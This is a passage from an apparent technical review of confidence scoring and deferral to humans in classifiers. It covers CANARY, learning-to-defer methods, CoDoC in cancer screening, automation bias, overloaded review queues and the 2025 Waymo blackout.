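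Li and colleagues also developed a training method called SURE+. It mixes and distorts the training images, looks for weights that still work well when changed slightly, and averages the weights over training. On CIFAR-100, it raised accuracy from 77.3% to 81.7% and lowered the near AURC with softmax alone from about 202 to 173. No second score had brought the ordinary network's near AURC below 196. With DINOv3, adding a second score to the ordinary network helped more than SURE+ did. It lowered the near AURC from 168 to 146, while SURE+ lowered it to 156.

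### CANARY

CANARY, which Shin and Kim published in October 2026, adds a distance to softmax without retraining the network. It starts from the idea that most distances between feature vectors repeat what softmax already contains, because they mainly measure how clearly an image belongs to one class and not another. CANARY tries to remove that part and keep the rest. An engineer prepares and uses it as follows:

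1. Take the feature vectors of the training images that the network classifies correctly, and find the 512 directions in which they vary most.
2. Remove those directions from each vector. What remains is the residual. For a transformer with 768 features, it has 256 dimensions.
3. For a new image, measure the distance from its residual to the 100th-nearest residual among training images of the predicted class.
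4. Convert the distance to a percentile: the share of correctly classified validation images that have a larger distance. Convert the top softmax score in the same way, to the share that have a lower score.
5. Combine the two percentiles with a weight w, chosen on ordinary validation images:

combined score = w × log(softmax percentile) + (1 − w) × log(residual percentile)

The percentiles put both signals on the same scale and spread out the softmax scores crowded near 1. Suppose two images are both at the 50th percentile for softmax, and w is 0.8. The first is at the 60th percentile for residual and the second is only at the 2nd, so the second is unusual for its predicted class. CANARY ranks the second image as if it had the first image's residual percentile but was at the 21st percentile for softmax. With w at 0.95, it would be ranked as if it were at the 42nd.

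Shin and Kim used five networks and 77 sets of changed ImageNet images, which makes 385 conditions. CANARY matched or improved on softmax in 382 of them by excess AURC and in 379 by AUROC. The largest loss was 0.0002 in AUROC, within the variation between random seeds. The gains were larger for networks whose softmax scores were worse at finding errors on ordinary images:

| Network | Softmax AUROC, ordinary images | Softmax AUROC, changed images | CANARY AUROC, changed images | Weight on softmax |
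|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 0.8783 | 0.8537 | 0.8545 | 0.95 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.8757 | 0.8389 | 0.8401 | 0.95 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 0.8714 | 0.8531 | 0.8576 | 0.80 |
| Swin-B | 0.8607 | 0.8298 | 0.8377 | 0.80 |
| EfficientNet-B4 | 0.8482 | 0.8318 | 0.8406 | 0.70 |

The pattern also held for two versions of ViT-B/16 that differed only in their final stage of training. CANARY improved AUROC by 0.08 percentage points on the version with the better softmax score and by 0.42 on the other. An engineer can therefore use ordinary validation images to estimate how much CANARY is likely to help before deploying it.

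The count of 382 makes the gains look larger than they are. CANARY follows softmax closely when w is near 1, so it has little room to do worse. Also, 375 of the 385 conditions apply artificial damage, such as blur or noise, to the same photographs. The average gain was largest on EfficientNet-B4, where CANARY reduced silent failures, averaged over all thresholds, from 155.3 to 153.3 per 1,000 images. Using ConvNeXt-B with plain softmax would have reduced them to 96.1. CANARY helped more on some natural changes. For example, it raised EfficientNet-B4's AUROC from 0.813 to 0.841 on drawings, sculptures and other renditions of familiar classes.

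There is also some doubt about why the method works. Shin and Kim varied the number of directions removed in step 2, including removing none, and the combined AUROC changed by at most 0.0021 on the five networks. They explain that the weighting leaves out information already in the softmax output. If so, removing the main directions saves storage but does little to make the warnings more accurate. Comparing an image only with its predicted class mattered more. On hard natural photographs, this improved every network's warnings, while comparing the image with the whole training set made one network's warnings worse.

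CANARY misses errors on images that look typical of the wrong class, because their residuals are ordinary and the classifier's predictions are confident. None of the 385 conditions includes an unseen class, so the results don't show whether CANARY would flag an image from one, such as a meerkat.

### How far the verdict has changed

The 2023 finding still holds when another score replaces softmax. In Shin and Kim's tests on ViT-B/16, ConvNeXt-B and EfficientNet-B4, every other score, used alone, had a lower average AUROC than softmax, and some were much lower. On ViT-B/16, distance to the nearest training images had an average AUROC of 0.494, slightly worse than random ranking.

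The fDBD score measures how far a feature vector is from the boundaries between classes. On renditions of familiar classes, such as drawings, it beat softmax on all five networks, by 1.3 to 3.8 percentage points of AUROC, and it also beat CANARY. But it was up to 6.6 points worse than softmax in other tests, so an engineer would have to know that the system would receive drawings before choosing fDBD.

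The 2026 results revise the broader conclusion that information outside the softmax score has no practical use. Adding a distance with a small weight can improve the ranking of errors with almost no drawback, and a second threshold can stop many images that are very unlike the training data. The improvement is small when the classifier's own score already works well, and a more accurate classifier often prevents more silent failures than any of these additions. A separate monitor is therefore worth adding to softmax, but there is little evidence for using one instead of it.

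The results are also hard to combine, because Shin and Kim tested changed images but no unseen classes, while Li and colleagues tested unseen classes but only ordinary images of the familiar ones. Which monitor is better can depend on how often each kind of input appears. Suppose one monitor prevents 10 errors per 1,000 inputs, all on familiar classes, and another prevents none of those but stops half of the images from unseen classes that would otherwise get through. The second prevents more errors only if more than 20 such images arrive per 1,000 inputs.

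An experiment to settle whether separate monitors do better would test the same trained classifiers on a mix of ordinary, changed and unfamiliar images, then repeat the test with different proportions of each. It would compare 64-bit softmax with SIRC, CANARY and a pair of thresholds, all with settings fixed before anyone saw the test images. It would also include an ensemble and a larger classifier, to check whether they could prevent more errors with the same amount of computation. The experiment would use several training runs and count silent failures at the coverage an operator would choose. If a monitor missed fewer failures than softmax at every plausible mixture, including those made up mostly of unfamiliar images that resemble the training images, the 2023 conclusion would no longer hold.

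## Handing the decision to a person

A low confidence score shows that a classifier may be wrong, but not that a person would do better. If a photograph is too blurred for the classifier, it may be too blurred for a person as well. This suggests that before handing over a case, the system also needs to estimate how likely the person is to get it right.

### The deferral rule

Let m be the model's chance of being right on a case, h the person's chance, and c the cost of asking, on a scale where an error costs 1. Then

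average cost of answering = 1 − m

average cost of deferring = (1 − h) + c

Deferring is cheaper when

h − c > m

This is Chow's rule with an abstention penalty of d = 1 − h + c, which now varies from case to case. Mozannar and Sontag (2020) proved in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* that the rule is optimal when asking carries no penalty of its own (c = 0), and noted that one is easy to add.

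Suppose asking costs 0.03, so that about 33 requests carry the same penalty as one error. Three kinds of photograph arrive:

| Photograph | Model right | Person right | Cost of answering | Cost of deferring | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp, and easier for the person | 85% | 95% | 0.15 | 0.08 | Defer |
| Sharp, and easier for the model | 85% | 80% | 0.15 | 0.23 | Answer |
| Blurred | 55% | 50% | 0.45 | 0.53 | Answer |

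The model gives both sharp photographs the same confidence score, so no threshold on that score can separate them. With a threshold of 0.80, the system would answer both and defer the blurred one. On 100 photographs of each kind, this would produce 80 errors, while the deferral rule would produce 65 with the same number of requests.

Neither option is good for the blurred photograph. If taking a second photograph added a loss of 0.05 and let the model answer with 90% accuracy, the average loss would fall from 0.45 to 0.15. The rule only picks whichever of two options has the lower average loss, so an engineer still has to look for a third.

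In the rule, h must be the person's chance of being right on the cases the system would defer, which may be much harder than average. Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021), in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, built a system to detect animals in photographs from motion-triggered cameras. Individual volunteers had been right on about 96% of the images used to set it up. When the researchers showed 198 people a sample of the images the system deferred, those people were right on only 58%. Part of the drop arose because the researchers chose the sample so that the model was wrong on half of it. Even so, using 96% for h would have greatly overestimated people's accuracy on the deferred images.

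### Learning when to defer

*Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) introduced the term "learning to defer" for training a model to take account of the person who receives its difficult cases. Its example is a system that detects melanoma, a skin cancer, but is poor at recognising melanomas without pigment. An ordinary system with a reject option would pass those cases to a doctor. But if the doctor is even worse at recognising them, the model should answer even though it is uncertain.

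Their training loss counts the mistakes of whichever party makes the decision:

system loss = sum over cases of (1 − s) × model's loss + s × person's loss

Here s is 1 if the system defers and 0 if it answers. If the person's loss is the same on every case, the problem becomes the older one with a fixed penalty for abstaining. Madras and colleagues tested the method on partly artificial data, with simulated decision-makers who were biased, were inconsistent or had extra information.

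Mozannar and Sontag found a simpler way to train such a system. They add one output to an ordinary classifier, for "defer", and apply softmax to all the outputs together. For each training example, the loss is

loss = −log(share for the right class) − (1 if the person was right, otherwise 0) × log(share for "defer")

The first part is the usual training loss. The second rewards deferring, but only on examples the person got right. With enough data and a flexible enough network, the shares that minimise the average loss are

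share for class k = probability of class k ÷ (1 + h)

share for "defer" = h ÷ (1 + h)

All the shares have the same denominator, so "defer" has the largest one exactly when h, the person's chance of being right, is greater than the probability of the most likely class. If a photograph has an 85% chance of showing an ape and the person has a 95% chance of being right, the shares are 0.44 for "ape", 0.08 for "bear" and 0.49 for "defer", so the system defers. If the person's chance is 80%, the shares are 0.47, 0.08 and 0.44, and the system answers "ape".

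One could instead train a classifier and a separate model of the person's accuracy, then compare their estimates. Mozannar and Sontag object that the classifier then cannot adapt to the person. A small network might do better by ignoring the cases the person handles well and concentrating on the rest. Training one network instead of two also needs less data. With 2,000 training images and a simulated expert who knew half of the ten classes, their system was right on 70% of images, compared with 62% for the separate models.

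They also used real people's answers to CIFAR-10 images, from a collection called CIFAR-10H. A randomly chosen person from the collection was right 95.2% of the time. The combined system reached 96.3%, answering 52% of the images itself with 99.2% accuracy. The people were therefore right on about 93% of the images it deferred to them, slightly below their usual rate. The system with two separate models reached 95.1%, so it was no better than always asking a person.

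Better accuracy does not guarantee fairer decisions. In a test on abusive tweets, Mozannar and Sontag compared how often harmless tweets were flagged in African-American English and in other English. The gap between the two rates was 0.23 for the classifier alone and 0.03 for a simulated expert, but 0.45 when the system chose between them by comparing confidence. The combined system's gap was about twice the classifier's because the gap depends on which tweets the classifier handles and which go to the expert.

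### Learning about the person

All these methods require human answers to cases whose true labels are available. Most data sets contain only the true labels, and paying experts to read thousands of cases again is expensive. For the CIFAR-10 test, Mozannar and Sontag used human answers to 5,000 images to train a model of when people err, then used it to predict whether people would err on each of the 50,000 training images.

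*No Need for Learning to Defer?* (2025) avoids training a deferral model. It uses conformal prediction to find the classes that the classifier cannot rule out, then sends the case to the expert who is best at telling those classes apart. On two data sets with several experts, this method matched or beat trained systems when data were scarce, and needed up to 91.3% fewer expert labels.

The person's accuracy can also change during the day. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms. The share of healthy cases they correctly cleared fell from 83% in the early morning to 72% in the late morning. A deferral rule that uses the average for the whole day will send too few cases to a fresh radiologist and too many to a tired one.

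Mou and colleagues use a recurrent network for the "defer" output, so that information carries over from one case to the next. The network receives each new image along with whether the person's last checked answer was right. The researchers tested it with simulated experts whose accuracy varied over time like that of three real CIFAR-10H annotators. The system was 3.3, 2.2 and 0.9 percentage points more accurate than one that ignored time. When they replayed the annotators' real answers, the gains were 3.8, 1.8 and 0.8 points, although the smallest could be due to chance.

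Most of this gain came from the network having already learned when each annotator tended to tire, so withholding all feedback about the person's answers reduced the gain by at most 0.36 points. The replay doesn't show that this pattern would hold on another day, since the researchers had derived each annotator's accuracy curve from the same 200 answers. Feedback mattered more when they added an unexpected drop in accuracy, but even then it contributed at most about 0.6 points. Once the system stops deferring to a tired person, it also receives no new answers from which to detect their recovery. Mou and colleagues suggest deferring occasionally to check.

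### A test on radiologists' readings

*Learning to Defer with Guidance on Real World Medical Data* (Sun, Strong and Noble, 2026) points out that tests of learning to defer usually simulate the human readers. The researchers instead used 324 chest X-rays that radiologists had read both with and without AI assistance, and looked at 14 possible findings, such as a fracture or an enlarged heart. Each radiologist had read a different selection of images, so the researchers pooled the readings into one average reader.

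On these data, the AI alone was right on 92.0% of findings, the radiologists alone on 91.9%, and the radiologists with AI assistance on 92.3%. Ordinary learning to defer, which chose between the AI and the unassisted reader, also got 92.0%, no better than the AI alone. Sun and colleagues then added the option of deferring and showing the reader the AI's prediction. Accuracy rose to 97.5%, and the system deferred 38% of cases.

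There are reasons to be cautious about the large gain. One version of the system reached 97.5% when its only input was the name of the finding. Without the image or the AI's score, it must have made the same choice for every patient for a given finding, like a fixed list of who should look for fractures and who should look for fluid. Ordinary learning to defer could have learned a similar list for its two options, and it isn't clear why that would have gained nothing. Sun and colleagues suspect overfitting. They also found gains on two larger data sets, but those had no readings with AI assistance, so the researchers simulated both those readings and the AI's own predictions.

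The result therefore gives more support for choosing between a person and the model by type of finding than by the model's uncertainty about each image. *CT-based artificial intelligence system complementing deep learning model and radiologist* (2025) suggests the same for liver scarring. Radiologists were better at diagnosing cirrhosis, the most advanced stage, and the model was better at the early stages. A system that chose between them reduced the number of scans a radiologist had to assess by 74% to 92%.

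### Breast screening and CoDoC

Breast screening is a natural place to try deferral because most mammograms are normal and reading them takes a lot of time. In the German programme, two radiologists read each examination independently. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* describes the work as repetitive, with hundreds of images a week and too few radiologists to read them.

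Leibig, Brehmer and colleagues (2022), in *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening*, proposed letting AI results change radiologists' work only when the results are confident. Their system clears examinations that it classifies as normal with high confidence and refers uncertain ones to a radiologist. It also checks for cancers that the radiologist may have missed. They evaluated the design on past examinations.

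Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues (2022), in *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis*, objected that thresholds chosen from a few cancers may fail on new patients. Their own system, CoDoC, appeared in *Nature Medicine* in 2023. It works with a finished diagnostic AI and needs three facts about each past case: the AI's score, the clinician's decision and the true diagnosis. An engineer sets it up as follows:

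1. Estimate how often clinicians are right at each AI score, separately for patients with and without the disease, and smooth the estimates so that a few unusual cases do not dominate.
2. Decide how much a missed disease matters compared with a false alarm.
3. Use these weights to compare the clinician with the AI at each score, and defer wherever the clinician has the advantage.

The largest test used past mammograms from 25,856 British women, 414 of whom had a confirmed breast cancer within 39 months. Sensitivity is the share of cancers a system finds, and specificity is the share of healthy women it correctly clears:

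| System | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| First reader alone | 62.7% | 92.8% |
| Two readers, with a third if needed | 67.6% | 96.1% |
| AI alone | 64.9% | 93.9% |
| CoDoC deferring to one reader | 64.4% | 96.5% |
| CoDoC deferring to two readers, set to avoid false alarms | 68.3% | 96.9% |
| CoDoC deferring to two readers, set to find cancers | 71.0% | 95.1% |

The most impressive setting, the one that avoids false alarms, found about as many cancers as double reading while reducing human reads from 2.1 to 0.7 per woman. Dvijotham and colleagues put the fall in false alarms at 25%, but the specificities in the table imply about 21%. For every 2,000 women, the setting that finds more cancers would detect about one more than double reading, but it would also recall about 20 more healthy women.

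The researchers also describe deferral to one reader as more accurate than double reading, while requiring only 15% of one reader's work. But at that setting, CoDoC found 64.4% of cancers and double reading found 67.6%. Under their statistical test, a system could lose up to five percentage points without being counted as worse, which is generous when the loss means missed cancers.

CoDoC's results on tuberculosis support the deferral rule more directly. Dvijotham and colleagues used chest X-rays from 23,954 people in Bangladesh, radiologists' readings, and five commercial AI systems. With three of the systems, deferring some cases raised specificity by 1.7 to 5.0 percentage points without a significant loss of sensitivity. Deferral did not help the two strongest systems. Even when the researchers gave CoDoC an unfair advantage by letting it use the test cases to choose up to ten score ranges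 for deferral, there was almost nothing to gain. Both systems had uncertain cases, but the radiologists did not outperform them on those cases by enough to make deferral worthwhile.

These studies replay past decisions, so they assume that clinicians would decide the same way after an AI had handed them the case. The choice of cases also affects the results. According to *ESR Essentials*, a set of recommendations from the European Society of Breast Imaging, AI did better than radiologists when both read selected mammograms in an experiment, but about as well as the radiologists' original readings when the mammograms came from consecutive women in screening programmes. Dvijotham and colleagues say that prospective studies, which follow new patients, must confirm the benefit.

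### What people do when a case arrives

*Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) tests the assumption that people decide normally when a classifier hands them a case. The researchers asked 259 clinicians to choose treatments for patients with acute respiratory failure, based on descriptions of 45 real cases. Each patient could have pneumonia, heart failure, a chronic lung disease, or any combination of these, and the AI gave a score for each condition.

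Each clinician first treated three patients without AI, then six with it. At random, some saw every AI score. For the others, the system withheld its wrong predictions, along with a few right ones, and displayed a message that the model "defers to you". The table covers the conditions for which it withheld or would have withheld a score:

| Measure | No AI | All scores shown | Wrong scores withheld |
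|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Needed treatments missed | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Unneeded treatments given | 40% | 55% | 41% |

Withholding wrong scores brought unneeded treatments back to the level seen without AI, but clinicians still missed more needed treatments than they did without AI. They missed about as many as the clinicians who saw the wrong scores. They may have taken the message to mean that the patient did not have the condition, although the researchers had made them confirm that it did not mean this. Jabbour and colleagues also suggest that the scores still on the screen drew clinicians' attention to the other conditions.

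The cases without AI always came first, so tiredness may explain part of the difference between those cases and the ones with AI. It cannot explain why the two AI groups missed treatments at a similar rate, because both saw the AI cases at the same stage. The handover was also better than a real system could manage, because the researchers used the true diagnoses to decide which scores to withhold, whereas a real system would leave some wrong scores on the screen. Missed treatments rose by 13 percentage points among clinicians who had never used such a tool and by 2 points among those who had, which suggests that experience may help. But the experienced group also included more physicians and more older people, and the study was too small to separate these explanations.

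Bondi and colleagues found that telling people an AI has deferred a decision to them can improve their accuracy. Participants looked at 80 camera images that the AI had deferred, some with no message, some with the AI's guess, some with a note that the AI had deferred, and some with both. Accuracy was 58.4% with no message and 61.9% with the note alone. The researchers think the note made people expect a difficult image and look harder.

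Showing people the model's guess reduced their accuracy on average. It raised accuracy by 5.1 percentage points when the guess was right but lowered it by 8.7 when the guess was wrong. People already tended to agree with the model on images it got right, so fewer of their answers needed correcting in those cases. They were also more likely to follow the guess when they were unsure of their own answer. Since a system defers the cases where its guesses are least reliable, these results are a good reason to hide the guess by default.

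The two experiments had conflicting results on whether it helps to tell people that the model is deferring to them. The animal task had one question per image, so when the model deferred, people had nothing else on the screen to rely on. The clinicians saw some scores for a patient even when others were missing. A designer therefore has to test the message on the actual task, with the people who will receive it.

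A driver also needs time to take over. By Gurău and colleagues' figures, a car at 108 kilometres an hour could travel 450 metres in the 15 seconds before its driver resumes control, and 1.2 kilometres in the 40 seconds before that control is stable. If the car's camera system flags an object 90 metres ahead as uncertain, the driver has three seconds at that speed to respond. A driver who has had nothing to do may also be less alert, and Mou and colleagues cite a test-track experiment that found signs of this in drivers' brain activity. Handing over can work when the problem is predictable, such as snow on the route ahead. For a sudden problem, the car needs a safe action it can take without the driver, like the emergency manoeuvres of Daftry and colleagues' drone.

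### When too many cases arrive at once

People can also become a bottleneck. Suppose a system receives 1,000 cases an hour and a person needs two minutes for each case it defers:

reviewers needed = cases per hour × (1 − coverage) × minutes per case ÷ 60

At 90% coverage, the system defers 100 cases an hour, which is 200 minutes of work, so it needs 3.3 reviewers. At 60% coverage, it needs 13.3.

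An organisation that normally sees 90% coverage might employ four reviewers, who together can handle 120 cases an hour. If a new scanner makes the images look unfamiliar and coverage falls to 60%, the reviewers will receive 400 cases an hour. After one hour, 280 will be waiting, and the last of them will wait another two hours and twenty minutes. This assumes the reviewers never take a break and work as accurately under pressure as before.

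A distribution shift affects many cases at once, so the system defers the most cases when reviewers have the least time to spare. This failure is hard to see in ordinary tests, which treat each case separately. The threshold guarantees for selective classifiers do not cover how many cases the system will defer once conditions change.

In the deferral rule, a queue raises c, the cost of asking. Suppose the person is right 95% of the time on a case and the model 85%. Deferring is worthwhile when c is 0.03, but not if a long wait raises c to 0.15. A system can therefore raise c as the queue grows, reserving reviewers for the cases where they improve most on the model. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) studies this problem for language models whose human experts have a backlog of cases. Its system has to learn during use, from answers that arrive late and only for the cases it deferred.

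Raising c keeps the review queue manageable, but it doesn't make the model more accurate on the cases it now has to answer. If the new scanner has made most of the model's answers unreliable, deferring fewer cases will replace delays with errors that nobody notices. The organisation then needs more reviewers or has to stop accepting cases.

### The San Francisco power cut

Waymo's driverless taxis ran into this problem in December 2025, when a power cut knocked out traffic lights across nearly a third of San Francisco. Cars stopped where they were or pulled over with their hazard lights on, and some blocked junctions, according to Fortune's *What happened when Waymo robotaxis met a San Francisco blackout* (2025). Waymo suspended service on the Saturday and resumed it on Sunday evening.

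Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) confirms that slow responses to its cars' requests for help added to the congestion in some cases. The cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask for confirmation that they are making the safest choice. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday, and the requests rose so sharply that a backlog formed.

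The statement gives no figures for requests, waiting times or staff, so it doesn't show how many of the stationary cars were waiting for an answer. Traffic was also jammed for other reasons, and police had to direct it by hand at some junctions. The evidence supports the view that an overloaded fallback worsened the disruption, but not that it caused all of it.

Waymo says it introduced the confirmation checks out of caution early in its deployment, and that they had worked in smaller power cuts. The checks caused few problems when a few cars requested confirmation, but many more when a large part of the fleet requested it at once. Stopping to wait is usually safe for one car, but many stationary cars can block a street that an ambulance needs.

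The company's main remedy was to give the cars information about power cuts so that they could cross dark junctions more decisively. This reduces requests by changing how the cars assess the situation. It will work if the cars were sending requests about junctions they could already handle. If some requests were justified, the change could also remove useful warnings, and the number of requests alone would not show whether it had.

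### What a trial would have to measure

To show whether a handover design reduces harm, a trial could compare at least three arrangements: people working without AI, people who see the AI's output on every case, and people who receive only the cases it defers. The trial should count the outcomes of all cases, including those the AI answered alone. These outcomes would include cancers that appear between screening rounds, cancers found at a late stage and unnecessary biopsies for breast screening, and collisions, blocked junctions and delays to emergency vehicles for driverless cars.

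If all the patients shared the same reviewers, assigning individual patients to the arrangements at random would not be enough, because one group's deferred cases would lengthen the queue for everyone else. It would be better to randomise whole clinics, or alternate the arrangements by week, and to record how long each case waited.

In its retrospective test, CoDoC's handover raised the share of cancers found from 67.6% to 71.0%. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of that size at the usual 5% significance level, such a trial would need about 2,900 cancers in each of its two groups. At the cancer rate in the British data, that means about 180,000 women per group, and more if the trial randomised clinics rather than individual women.

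Smaller experiments can answer some questions first. Researchers could randomise the wording of the handover message, or whether reviewers see the AI's guess, and repeat the measurements after several months to see whether people adjust. They could also send reviewers a planned surge of old cases with known answers, so that no patient is at risk. This would show how far accuracy falls as the queue grows, which designers need to know to set the deferral rule's penalty for asking a person.
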